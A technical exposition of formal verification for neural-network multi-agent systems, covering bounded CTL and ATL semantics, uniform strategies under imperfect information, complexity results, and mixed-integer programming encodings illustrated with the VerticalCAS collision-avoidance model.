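The ownship's pilot cannot enforce safety, because climbing fails if the intruder climbs and descending fails if the intruder descends. So ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe is false. The intruder's pilot cannot prevent safety, because whichever move the intruder makes, the ownship might make the opposite one. So ⟦int⟧X safe is true. By symmetry, neither pilot can enforce or prevent safety.

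The two formulas differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe: there is an a such that for every b, (a, b) is safe.

intX safe: for every b there is an a such that (a, b) is safe.

The first formula requires a single action that works whatever the intruder does, whereas intX safe allows the action to depend on the intruder's. An action that works against every intruder action also works against each one separately, so ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe implies intX safe. The table is a counterexample to the converse. Alur and colleagues use a game with the same structure to make this point for ATL in general.

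The gap exists because the pilots choose simultaneously. If the ownship's pilot could hear the intruder's decision before choosing, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe would be true as well. Alur and colleagues show this with two processes that each control a variable, both initially false. Process b can ensure that the variables are equal after the next step only if it can react to the other process's move within the same step. Alur and colleagues also point out that "can enforce" and "the others can't prevent" coincide in games where only one player has a choice in each state, as with the train and the controller.

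### The two aircraft formulas

In the VCAS[2] experiments, Akintunde and colleagues check two formulas for k from 1 to 5:

⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe and intX^k safe.

The first formula implies the second, intX^k safe, but not vice versa. If only the second is true, that offers little reassurance to the ownship's pilot, who would have to guess the intruder's acceleration correctly, possibly several times in a row. It does show that the intruder can't force the aircraft to be in the danger zone at step k.

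For k = 1, the difference does not matter for real aircraft dynamics. After one second, the altitude gap is a fixed number minus half the ownship's acceleration plus half the intruder's. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 ft/s², so the pilots together can shift the gap by at most 11.7 feet either way. The zone is 200 feet high, so at most one of its edges is within reach. If that is the upper edge, with the intruder above, the ownship's best choice is the lowest permitted acceleration, whatever the intruder does. So if the ownship has a good response to every intruder action, this acceleration is a good response to all of them, and the two formulas are equivalent.

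Over more seconds they could differ. Both edges may be within reach, as in the example where the pilots have to choose different directions. The accelerations a pilot may use also depend on the advisories, and therefore on what both aircraft did earlier. But the disadvantage of choosing simultaneously is smaller than in the one-step example, because a strategy for the ownship can respond to the intruder's choice one second later if the pilot can tell what it was.

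Both formulas also concern step k alone. A pilot who can make the aircraft safe after three seconds may be unable to make them safe after four, and the three-second strategy may pass through the danger zone on the way. Nor does the conjunction of ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X¹ safe, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X² safe and so on ensure continuous safety, since each of them could require a different strategy. The formula for continuous safety nests them, as EG^k does:

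⟨⟨own⟩⟩X (safe ∧ ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X (safe ∧ …)).

### What the bounded logics can't express

Bounded CTL cannot express "forever". AG^k "not in a hole" is true of the walker for every k, but no single bounded CTL formula covers all k at once. Bounded CTL also cannot express "eventually" without a deadline. Akintunde and colleagues left both out because verification is undecidable with them.

Bounded results settle some unbounded questions. If AG^k safe is false, the aircraft are not safe forever, and if AF^k "at the goal" is true, the walker eventually gets there. The opposite results leave the unbounded question open, because the aircraft could become unsafe, or the walker could reach the goal, at step k + 1.

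Some later tools handle unlimited time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers both bounded and unbounded formulas for neural agents, but in linear temporal logic, which has no operators for coalitions. *ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for the full strategic logic ATL∗ on both infinite and finite runs. Its evaluation, on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario, found that checking finite runs was substantially faster, so a bound on time can be useful even where it isn't necessary.

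Like the one-agent model, the two logics have no probabilities, so one path can make an AF^k formula false, however unlikely that path is. For the walker, AF^k "at the goal" is false for every k because the walker can keep sliding against the edge. But if the intended direction and the two slides are equally likely, the walker reaches the goal with probability 1, after 16.5 steps on average. Probabilistic versions of ATL exist, and *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies one. Adding probabilities to bounded ATL would require adding them to the neural interpreted system too.

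Bounded CTL and bounded ATL don't have operators for knowledge either. A formula can refer to the advisory that a pilot has received, since that is part of the global state, but it can't express that the pilot *knows* the intruder is below. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge extend ATL with such operators in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*. They would be useful here for asking what an agent can infer from the perception its network supplies.

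The last limitation is that a formula can't refer back to a strategy. ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ means only that the ownship has some strategy. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) points out that in ATL∗, putting one coalition operator directly in front of another has no effect, because the inner operator discards the outer one's strategy. In bounded ATL a step always separates the two operators, but the earlier strategy is still discarded. In ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X ⟨⟨int⟩⟩X safe, the ownship first steers to a state from which the intruder alone can ensure safety. In the second step the ownship counts as an opponent, even if its pilot would have kept to a plan.

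*Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) removes this limitation with Strategy Logic, in which a variable x stands for a strategy and a formula can assign x to one or more agents. We can then ask whether a single strategy keeps the aircraft apart if both pilots follow it, which is a natural question for a collision-avoidance system installed in both cockpits. In the example with one choice each, the answer is no, because pilots who see the same situation and follow the same strategy both climb or both descend. Bounded ATL can express only that the two pilots can reach safety together, ⟨⟨own, int⟩⟩X safe, which is true.

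*A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (2012) gives a similar example from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The question is whether the red player has a strategy that wins even when blue copies it. The extra expressiveness makes formulas harder to check. Mogavero and colleagues prove that the time needed to check full Strategy Logic grows faster with formula length than any fixed tower of exponentials. Their proof is for ordinary game models without neural networks.

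## What it means to say that an agent has a strategy

In the ordinary sense, a pilot with a strategy for staying safe has a plan that works using only the information available in the cockpit. The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe can be true when no such plan exists, because under its truth conditions the pilot's choices can depend on facts the pilot can't observe, such as the exact altitude gap.

### The 2020 definition

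In a neural interpreted system, an agent's local state consists of its private state and its current percept. Akintunde and colleagues stipulate that agents are aware only of their local states. They define a strategy as a function that maps each local state to a set of actions, all of which the agent's rule must permit. A joint strategy for a coalition is a list of such functions, one for each member.

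This seems to respect the agent's limits. The strategy is memoryless, meaning that it ignores earlier states, and its only input is the local state. But it returns a set, and someone still has to pick an action from that set. For two steps, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X² φ is true in a state q₀ if

there is a joint strategy s and an action α₀ in s(q₀) such that for every state q₁ that can follow,
there is an action α₁ in s(q₁) such that φ is true in every state q₂ that can follow.

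The strategy must return the same set of actions in two states that look identical to all the coalition's members. But since α₁ comes after q₁ in this list, the coalition may pick a different action from that set in each state.

Requiring a joint strategy doesn't narrow down the coalition's options, because one strategy always returns every permitted action. It offers whatever any other strategy offers, so if some strategy makes the clause true, this one does too. We can therefore delete "there is a joint strategy" and let α₀ and α₁ range over all permitted actions without changing which formulas are true. In the resulting game, the coalition sees the entire global state before each move. The equivalence between k-step ability and k nested one-step abilities depends on this freedom to choose any permitted action in each global state. The proof by Akintunde and colleagues replaces the single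 joint strategy with a separate one for each state the system might reach.

The word "memoryless" has no effect either. Suppose a car at a stop line can either wait or go. If it goes, it is in the intersection one step later and across the step after that. To be in the intersection at exactly step 2, it must wait once and then go. It is in the same state both times it chooses, so a strategy with one fixed action per state would make it go at once or never. Under the 2020 definition, the formula saying that the car has a strategy for being in the intersection at step 2 is still true, because the strategy can return both actions and the choice between them can change from one step to the next.

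A strategy is uniform if it picks the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. Akintunde and colleagues (2020) state that their strategies are non-uniform, and that they took the definition from MCMAS, an earlier model checker for multi-agent systems with finitely many states. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, acknowledge that this definition allows an element of "guessing", which they say is not considered useful for reasoning about abilities. MCMAS can check formulas with or without uniformity, but Akintunde and colleagues adopt only the version without it.

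### Two states that look alike

A simplified version of the two-aircraft model shows what can go wrong. Both aircraft fly level, the intruder can't accelerate, and the ownship's pilot may accelerate at 3 ft/s² upward or downward. There are two starting states, one with the intruder 99 feet above and one with it 99 feet below. The danger zone extends 100 feet in each direction, and one second of acceleration changes the gap by 1.5 feet:

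| | Pilot accelerates upward | Pilot accelerates downward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Intruder 99 ft above** | 97.5 ft apart, unsafe | 100.5 ft apart, safe |
| **Intruder 99 ft below** | 100.5 ft apart, safe | 97.5 ft apart, unsafe |

In either state the pilot has an action that leads to safety, so ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X safe holds. But the pilot's local state contains only the climb rate and the advisory, and these are the same in both states. The climb rate is zero, and the advisory is "clear of conflict" because the model fixes the initial percept. A controller with only these two inputs has to act the same way in both states, so it fails in one of them. Memory wouldn't help, since nothing has happened yet. Tossing a coin wouldn't guarantee safety either, since it would work only half the time.

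A perception network is meant to make such states look different, for instance by advising a descent in the first and a climb in the second. The formula is a poor test of whether it does, because the formula's truth depends on the dynamics and the actions the rule permits, and the percept affects what the coalition can do only through those permitted actions. Suppose we replaced the network with one that outputs "clear of conflict" for every input, under a rule that permits both accelerations for that advisory. ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe would then be true from both starting states for every k, because the pilot in the formula would accelerate in the right direction each time without help from the network. A more informative network could even make the formula false, if its advisories led the rule to permit fewer actions.

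Logicians noticed the problem long before anyone applied these logics to neural networks. Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, found it in an extension of ATL with knowledge operators. His example is a three-card game in which the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. Each of two players gets a card, and the first player may keep his or trade it for the one left in the deck. If he holds the ace, keeping it wins against a king and trading it wins against a queen. Every deal has a winning move, so the formula "the first player has a strategy to win" is true. So is "the first player *knows* that he has a strategy to win", even though he can't tell which move wins. Jamroga concluded that such formulas describe what players may happen to bring about, whereas ATL was originally meant to describe what they can enforce.

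His fix was to require the same action after histories that look the same. The first player then has no winning strategy at the start of the game, though he and the dealer together do. But Jamroga pointed out that the fix is incomplete. Once the dealer has dealt a particular hand, the formula becomes true again, because "always keep" and "always trade" are both uniform strategies and one of them wins from that deal.

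The same loophole applies to the two aircraft states. "Always down" works from the first and "always up" from the second, both are uniform, and the formula is evaluated at one state at a time. To exclude this, a single strategy has to work from every state that the agent considers possible. The literature calls this subjective ability, as opposed to objective ability, which requires success only from the actual state. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) uses the subjective version and compares it to bridge or poker, where the challenge is to find a strategy that wins against all the hands the opponents might hold. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* treats the two versions as equally relevant. When MCMAS checks a formula under uniformity, it requires one uniform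 choice of actions to satisfy the formula in all the initial states, which would rule out this loophole in the aircraft example.

### Protectors and attackers

A fully informed agent can do anything a less informed one can, since it can ignore the extra information. So if an agent can't reach a goal with full information, it can't reach it with less. Jamroga and colleagues use this to get an upper bound on real abilities with little computation. They interpret the fully informed operator as describing what a group might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

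How much a verdict is worth therefore depends on which formula it concerns:

| Formula | If it is true | If it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X^k safe | Γ may still be unable to ensure safety, for lack of information | Γ can't ensure safety |
| ⟦Γ⟧X^k safe | Γ can't force a violation at step k | Γ could force a violation with full information, but perhaps not with what it sees |

Real agents may know less than their strategies assume, so the claim that a group can keep the system safe may be too optimistic, while the claim that a group can't enforce a given harm is conservative. For example, if ⟦int⟧X^k safe is true of the two aircraft, it holds even for an intruder who knows the altitudes, climb rates and advisories of both at every moment. A real intruder knows less, so it is no more dangerous.

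A harm can happen even if an agent cannot force it. The ownship's pilot may have a good response but lack the information to find it, and the intruder can then succeed by luck. To exclude the harm altogether, one has to check that the aircraft are safe on all paths, a property that doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

An agent with limited information can sometimes achieve as much as a fully informed one. Jamroga and colleagues describe an election in which a coercer wants a voter to choose a particular candidate. The voter can hand over proof of the vote or refuse to, and the coercer can't tell how a voter who refused has voted. But the coercer can punish anyone who doesn't prove that they voted as instructed. This strategy is uniform, and it ensures that the voter either obeys or is punished. The fully informed and uniform readings differ only when states that the agent can't tell apart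 require different actions.

One way to confirm an optimistic verdict is to guess a simple strategy that uses only the local state, such as "always use the strongest acceleration the advisory permits", write it into the agent's rule, and check that all paths are safe. A positive result establishes that the agent really has the ability, while a negative result shows only that this guess was wrong.

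### What uniformity and memory would cost

Building uniformity into the logic makes model checking harder, and for finite systems researchers have worked out in some detail how much harder. With fully informed agents, model checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The algorithm works backward from the goal. It finds the states from which the coalition can reach the goal in one step, then those from which it can reach the first set in one step, and so on.

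This method fails when strategies must be uniform, because an action chosen in one state commits the agent to the same action in every state that looks the same to it, including states on other paths. Bulling and Jamroga describe the failure of these step-by-step characterizations as an important feature of ATL under imperfect information. Jamroga and colleagues show that the naive step-by-step translation can be true when no uniform strategy exists and false when one does. The 2020 encoding uses the same kind of decomposition, treating k-step ability as nested one-step abilities, so it would also fail if strategies had to be uniform.

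The obvious alternative is to search through the uniform strategies, but with 30 distinguishable local states and two actions in each, there are 2³⁰, more than a billion. In *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ^P_2-complete*, Jamroga and Dix place the problem in Δ₂P, the class of problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. They had earlier published a different answer, and they credit Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, with the right intuition. According to *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013), the uniformity constraint accounts for all the additional complexity of games with imperfect information.

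This takes a lot of computation, but there are ways to approach it. MCMAS derives the uniform versions of a system and searches for one that satisfies the formula. In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga present a dedicated algorithm for memoryless uniform strategies and argue that this variant of ATL is probably the most appropriate for multi-agent systems. Jamroga and colleagues avoid the exact problem by computing a lower bound as well as the fully informed upper bound. If the lower bound is true or the upper bound is false, the question is settled.

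Verification is harder when agents have memory. An agent with perfect recall can base its choice on everything it has observed so far, which may help it distinguish states that look the same now. The undecidability result of Alur and colleagues concerns such agents, but it relied on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied the proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

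Any Turing machine (an idealized computer with an unlimited tape) can be turned into a game with three agents, in which the first two can avoid an error state forever exactly if the machine never halts. The third agent's choices split the game into branches, which stand for the cells of the tape and the gaps between them. The first two agents each observe a single bit, and neighboring branches look the same to one agent or the other. Each agent must act the same way after histories that look the same to it, so information passes from cell to cell, and the pair can avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's computation. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide in general whether the pair has such a strategy.

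The proof depends on the goal having no deadline. A finite system with a fixed horizon has only finitely many histories, so a program could in principle try every strategy, and the theorem doesn't rule out a decidable bounded ATL with perfect recall. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that even without a deadline, the problem is decidable if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, as when each agent sees at least as much as the next.

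Limited memory is a common compromise, and Schobbens considered it fairly realistic and reasonably light on computation. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone use it to approximate perfect recall. Their algorithm may not give an answer, but any answer it gives is correct. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's memory as a small automaton. The automaton can do strictly more than remember the last few states, and it doesn't raise the worst-case complexity in that paper's setting. In a neural interpreted system, the modeler can get a similar effect by storing the last few percepts in the private state.

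All these complexity results concern finite systems. Neural interpreted systems pose a further difficulty because starting altitudes and climb rates vary continuously, so a uniform strategy is a function on a continuum. The existing procedure searches for a single initial state in which the formula fails. In the example with the intruder 99 feet above or below, the two states form a counterexample only as a pair, so an integer program that describes the possible futures of one starting state can't find it.

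### Which part is learned

So far the agent has had something to choose. In the one-agent model, by contrast, the network is the whole policy and fixes one action per state. To put such an agent into a neural interpreted system, let the percept be the action the network selects, and let the rule permit only that action. "There is a permitted action" and "for every permitted action" then mean the same thing, and the strategic operators reduce to those of CTL:

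⟨⟨a⟩⟩X^k φ = AX^k φ and ⟦a⟧X^k φ = EX^k φ.

Saying that this agent has a strategy for staying safe means only that the system is safe on all paths at step k. Uniformity is no longer an issue, because the network already selects the same action for the same input. Akintunde and colleagues remark that earlier work on loops with fully neural controllers concerned safety and not strategy. Those loops had a single controller with a fixed policy, so safety was the only question to ask.

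When a policy picks its action at random, the random draw should be modeled as an action of the environment. If every action the policy could pick were instead listed as permitted for the agent, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ would count results the agent reaches only by luck as results it can ensure.

Ability is a substantive question when the network only perceives and a person or another component decides what to do. In the two-aircraft model, if ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe were false, it would mean that from some starting state the advisories and the rule leave the pilot no way to guarantee safety at step k, however skilled the pilot is. This result would be useful for assessing a learned advisory system, and it is more reliable than a true result because extra information wouldn't help the pilot.

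The claim that an agent has a strategy can also be substantive when the learned policy is fixed but other agents are free. For example, we can ask whether an intruder can force a trained autopilot into the danger zone after k steps, written ⟨⟨int⟩⟩X^k unsafe. If the intruder makes all the remaining choices, this only asks whether some path leads there. If a third aircraft or a gust of wind can also affect the outcome, one such path isn't enough, because the intruder has to succeed whatever they do.

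Finally, a modeler can deliberately leave the agent's actions open to bound what it could do. Suppose the rule permits every action the hardware can carry out, and ⟦a⟧X^k safe is true. Removing actions from an agent never gives it new abilities, so the result covers any policy that uses only those actions, including policies trained later. However, the result depends on the other agents responding well. If they are simple programs that don't respond to threats, the relevant check is AX^k safe, with those programs in the model and the agent's actions still open.

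The same reasoning applies to the experiments in which each pilot can choose from at most two accelerations at each step. For ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe, limiting the ownship's pilot is cautious, since a real pilot with more options could do at least as well. Limiting the intruder is not cautious, because the real intruder might have an acceleration that defeats the strategy. ⟦int⟧X^k safe is likewise harder to satisfy when the ownship has fewer options and easier when the intruder has fewer.

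### Can and will

An agent may have an ability that its behavior doesn't show. In the three-second VerticalCAS example, a pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and always accelerates at g/4 ends up in the danger zone. If the advisory stays the same, a pilot who always accelerates at g/3 ends up outside it, 109.8 feet above the intruder. If we treat the pilot as an agent, ⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩X³ safe is true in the starting state whichever of the two is flying. Requiring strategies to be uniform doesn't change this, since "always g/3" is a uniform strategy.

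To find out what a particular pilot or controller will do, one has to put it into the model. Call the model *open* if the rule permits several actions and *closed* if a given controller picks one of them. For the same starting states, each of these claims implies the next:

1. In the open model, all paths are safe at step k.
2. In the closed model, all paths are safe at step k.
3. In the open model, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe is true.

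The third claim doesn't imply the second, because the controller may choose badly, and the second doesn't imply the first, because a different controller might choose badly. So no single formula about the open model can show both that the agent has a choice and that it will choose well. Refuting the third claim is more useful, because it also refutes the second and shows that no amount of training will produce a controller that is safe on every path from every starting state.

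A positive result also gives little help in building such a controller. The 2020 procedure returns "holds" when it finds no starting state that violates the formula, so it shows that good choices exist but doesn't list them, and training might not find them.

Some logicians have tried to connect the two notions. Jamroga's *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* proves that a rational player knows that he will succeed if and only if he knows how to play to succeed. The equivalence requires knowing *how*, which is the uniform kind of ability, and it fails for coalitions. For example, two pilots who must choose different directions have two equally good joint plans, but without an agreement they may follow different plans and choose the same direction. A trained network is not a rational player in this sense, since training does not guarantee that it uses a winning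 strategy whenever it has one.

Herzig, Lorini and Walther, in *Reasoning about actions meets strategic logics*, put actions into the formulas, so one can state what agents are able to do given that some of them have committed to particular actions. For example, one could ask whether the ownship can stay safe if the intruder is committed to a climb. But the user assumes this commitment by writing it into the formula. Whether a trained intruder would keep to it depends on its network and has to be checked in a closed model.

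## Turning a system and a formula into integer programs

Akintunde and colleagues build their integer programs in stages, from a single hidden unit up through the network and the transition to the formula.

A system with a one-number state is enough to show every stage. The state x starts anywhere from 0 to 0.9. A network with one hidden unit computes

a = ReLU(2x − 1),

and the next state is either x + a or x − a. A state is safe if x < 1.8.

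This system is easy to analyse by hand, which gives three answers that the encoding should reproduce. If x is at most 0.5, the unit outputs 0 and the state doesn't change. If x is above 0.5, plus leads to 3x − 1 and minus leads to 1 − x. The largest possible state after one step is 3 · 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, so AX safe is true. AX² safe is false, because 0.7 can go to 1.1 and then to 2.3. Now suppose a controller picks the sign. If it always picks minus, the state is between 0 and 0.5 after one step and then doesn't change, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X² safe is true.

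### One hidden unit

Let z be the input of a hidden unit (here 2x − 1) and a its output. Suppose we know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints give a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If δ is 0, the first and third give a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. These two cases are the two straight pieces of the ReLU. In each case, u or l is large enough that one constraint has no effect. The "big-M method" is named after this large constant, M.

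In the example, x between 0 and 0.9 means that z is between −1 and 0.8, so the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ 2x − 1, a ≤ 0.8δ, a ≤ 2x − δ.

For x = 0.7, δ = 0 would require both a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0.4, so δ must be 1, which gives a = 0.4.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that these constraints match the ReLU exactly as long as the bounds are valid. With invalid bounds, the solver can miss violations. For example, if we mistakenly set u to 0.2, the constraint a ≤ 0.2δ would exclude every starting state above 0.6. The violations of AX² safe all start above 0.64, so the solver would find none, and the procedure would wrongly report that the formula holds.

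Bounds that are too wide don't change the answer, but they make it harder to find. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, called the relaxation. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original program. Otherwise the solver may have to try δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and the number of cases multiplies when there are many units. At x = 0.5, the true output of the unit is 0. The relaxation allows any output up to 0.44 with the bounds −1 and 0.8, but up to 50 with −100 and 100, so the wider bounds rule out very little.

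In their 2018 paper, Akintunde and colleagues used one constant M for the whole network, larger than the magnitude of any unit's input. Their later papers compute separate bounds for each unit. Some units then need no δ. As *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) explains, we can write a = z if l is at least 0, and a = 0 if u is at most 0.

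Wide bounds also reduce accuracy. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. It can therefore treat δ = 0.00001 as 0. With u = 100, the unit may output 0.001 when it should output 0. With u = 0.8, the error is at most 0.000008. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls such an error a "trickle flow". In a loop, the next copy of the network takes the wrong value as input and can amplify it.

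### From a unit to a transition

To encode a whole network, we write these constraints for every hidden unit and add an equation setting each unit's input to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The number of constraints is proportional to the size of the network. In VerticalCAS, each of the nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 units, so encoding all of them takes up to 900 switches (variables that must be 0 or 1). Selecting the network that matches the previous advisory takes up to nine more. Akintunde and colleagues leave out the networks for advisories that the bounds already exclude. For example, the previous advisory in the first step is always "clear of conflict", so one network is enough.

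The next building block is the transition. If a state has b successors, Akintunde and colleagues write Cᵢ(x, y) for the constraints which state that y is the i-th successor of x. They contain the network, which computes the action from x, and the i-th response of the environment. In the example:

- C₊(x, y) consists of the four constraints on a and δ, together with y = x + a.
- C₋(x, y) consists of the same four constraints, together with y = x − a.

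The papers state that this works for every piecewise linear function, and that the solutions of Cᵢ(x, y) are exactly the pairs of a state and its i-th successor. Strictly, this is true only of functions without jumps. The choice of the highest-scoring advisory jumps when the top two scores are equal, and since a MILP can't contain strict inequalities, its constraints have to allow both advisories at an exact tie. The program still includes all the real behavior, so a verdict of "holds" remains correct. A violation that depends on an exact tie might not be real, but the solver's numerical tolerance already prevents it from reliably distinguishing exact ties from near ties.

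### Why the procedure looks for a violation

The formula must be true in every initial state, but a solver can only find one assignment. The procedure therefore negates the formula and looks for an initial state in which the negation is true. The formula holds if the integer program has no solution, and any solution contains a counterexample.

The negation of AX safe is EX unsafe, which is true in x if some successor y is at least 1.8. To let the solver pick the successor, we add a switch p for plus and a switch m for minus. The complete program is:

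- 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ 2x − 1, a ≤ 0.8δ, a ≤ 2x − δ
- (p = 1) ⇒ y = x + a
- (m = 1) ⇒ y = x − a
- p + m = 1
- y ≥ 1.8
- δ, p and m are each 0 or 1.

The lines with arrows are indicator constraints, which apply only if the switch has the given value. The major commercial solvers accept them directly, so the user doesn't have to supply a big M. This program has no solution because y can't exceed 1.7, so AX safe holds.

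The constraint y ≥ 1.8 is non-strict because the logic's own inequalities are strict. Gurobi doesn't accept strict constraints such as y > 1.8, partly because they can leave a problem with no optimal solution. For example, y has no minimum when y > 1.8, because the boundary is excluded. The other reason is that Gurobi couldn't enforce the difference between > and ≥, since its default tolerance for rounding error lets y = 1.7999995 satisfy y ≥ 1.8.

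### The second step and its bounds

AX² safe requires a second transition, from y to a third state w. The second copy of the unit has the input 2y − 1, and its constraints also need bounds, which we derive from the range of y.

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest result of each operation from the lowest and highest values of its inputs. Since x is between 0 and 0.9 and a is between 0 and 0.8, it gives

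x + a: from 0 to 1.7

x − a: from 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

The program doesn't fix in advance which of the two successors y is, so its bounds on y have to cover both. These bounds are [−0.8, 1.7], whereas the exact range of y is [0, 1.7]. The lower bound of −0.8 combines the smallest x with the largest a, although a is 0.8 only when x is 0.9.

With these bounds, 2y − 1 lies between −2.6 and 2.4. We remove y ≥ 1.8 from the first program and add:

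- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 2y − 1, a₂ ≤ 2.4δ₂, a₂ ≤ 2y − 1 + 2.6(1 − δ₂)
- (p₂ = 1) ⇒ w = y + a₂
- (m₂ = 1) ⇒ w = y − a₂
- p₂ + m₂ = 1
- w ≥ 1.8
- δ₂, p₂ and m₂ are each 0 or 1.

One solution of this program is x = 0.7, a = 0.4, y = 1.1, a₂ = 1.2 and w = 2.3, with δ, p, δ₂ and p₂ equal to 1. So AX² safe fails, and the values of x, y and w form a path that violates it.

The bounds get looser with every step. Interval arithmetic puts w between −3.2 and 4.1, while the exact range is from −0.7 to 4.1. This looseness carries over to every later copy of the network, so a long horizon can produce a program with a very weak relaxation even if the bounds for the first few steps are tight.

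A more precise method, symbolic propagation, tracks linear expressions in the input instead of plain numbers. In the example, the unit's output never exceeds (8/9)x, so x − a is at least x/9 and can't be negative, which recovers the exact range of y. Akintunde and colleagues use symbolic propagation inside the networks but ordinary interval arithmetic for the environment's response, where the loose bound in this example arises, so their method would still give −0.8.

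A solver can also compute the bounds. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes a technique that minimizes and maximizes each unit's input subject to the network's constraints, usually with the switches allowed to take fractional values. This takes two linear programs per unit, or 200 for one VerticalCAS network, before the main search begins. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) also encodes neural networks in feedback loops as MILPs, but it gets tighter bounds from CROWN, which makes a backward pass through the network. The paper also mentions a formulation of the ReLU with the tightest possible relaxation, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the unit.

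A single set of bounds covering several successors is especially loose when the states are discrete. Suppose the walker on ice is on tile 5, in the center, and tries to move down. It lands on tile 8, or slides to 4 or 6. Bounds computed separately for each successor are exact, but shared bounds only restrict x₄, x₆ and x₈ to values between 0 and 1, which also allows a walker on all three tiles at once. The bounds for the next copy of the network then have to cover these impossible inputs as well.

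### One program for any formula

In the monolithic encoding, Akintunde and colleagues translate the whole negated formula into a single MILP. They start at the formula's outermost operator and work inward, with one rule for each operator of bounded CTL. Each application of a rule introduces new variables.

| Formula, evaluated in state x | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Linear inequality | The same inequality, on x |
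| φ ∧ ψ | The constraints for φ and those for ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | A switch δ, with (δ = 1) ⇒ the constraints for φ and (δ = 0) ⇒ the constraints for ψ |
| EX φ | One new state y and b switches that add up to 1, with (δᵢ = 1) ⇒ Cᵢ(x, y); the constraints for φ on y |
| AX φ | b new states, with Cᵢ(x, yᵢ) for every i; the constraints for φ on every yᵢ |

These rules are enough because EX^k means k nested EX's, and AX^k means k nested AX's. Finally, the procedure adds the constraints that describe the initial states.

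Akintunde and colleagues prove, by induction on the structure of the formula, that a state s satisfies a formula exactly when the program for that formula has a solution with x = s. The case of an inequality is immediate. A solution for EX φ consists of a choice of i, a solution of Cᵢ(x, y) and a solution of the program for φ with the same y. By the induction hypothesis, the program for φ has such a solution exactly when y satisfies φ. AX φ requires a solution of this kind for every successor, and these solutions can be combined into one assignment because they share no variables except x. Therefore, the procedure returns "false" if and only if some initial state violates the original formula.

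The rules assume that every state has exactly b successors. If a state has fewer, the papers propose adding dummy successors in which every atomic statement is false. This works for EX but not for AX, since one dummy would make AX safe false even if all the real successors were safe. Listing a real successor more than once easily avoids this mistake. The VerticalCAS model already does this when the pilot complies with the advisory, because all three accelerations are then 0.

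### How the program grows

The rule for EX adds one new state, and the rule for AX adds b new states, each with its own copy of everything that follows. The rules are applied to the negated formula, in which E and A have changed places. AX^k safe therefore becomes EX^k unsafe, and the program needs only a chain of k new states, because a counterexample to safety is a single path. The size of the program is proportional to k · b times the size of the system.

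The published counts match this. For VerticalCAS, Akintunde and colleagues report a monolithic program with 2,996 variables for one step and 17,951 for six, an increase of 2,991 per step. In their 2018 pendulum experiments, where each state has only one successor, they needed about 973 variables per step, 246 of them binary.

The program for EX^k goal is much larger. The formula's negation is true when every path misses the goal at step k, so the solver has to follow all the paths at once to confirm it for a given starting state. With three successors per state and ten steps, the AX rule creates 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 new states, compared with ten in the chain for AX¹⁰ safe.

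The way a formula is written matters too. By its definition, AG^k safe is the conjunction AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AX^k safe. If we translate this literally, each conjunct gets a chain of its own, and for k = 10 these add up to 55 new states. Akintunde and colleagues write the equivalent formula

AX (safe ∧ AX (safe ∧ … )),

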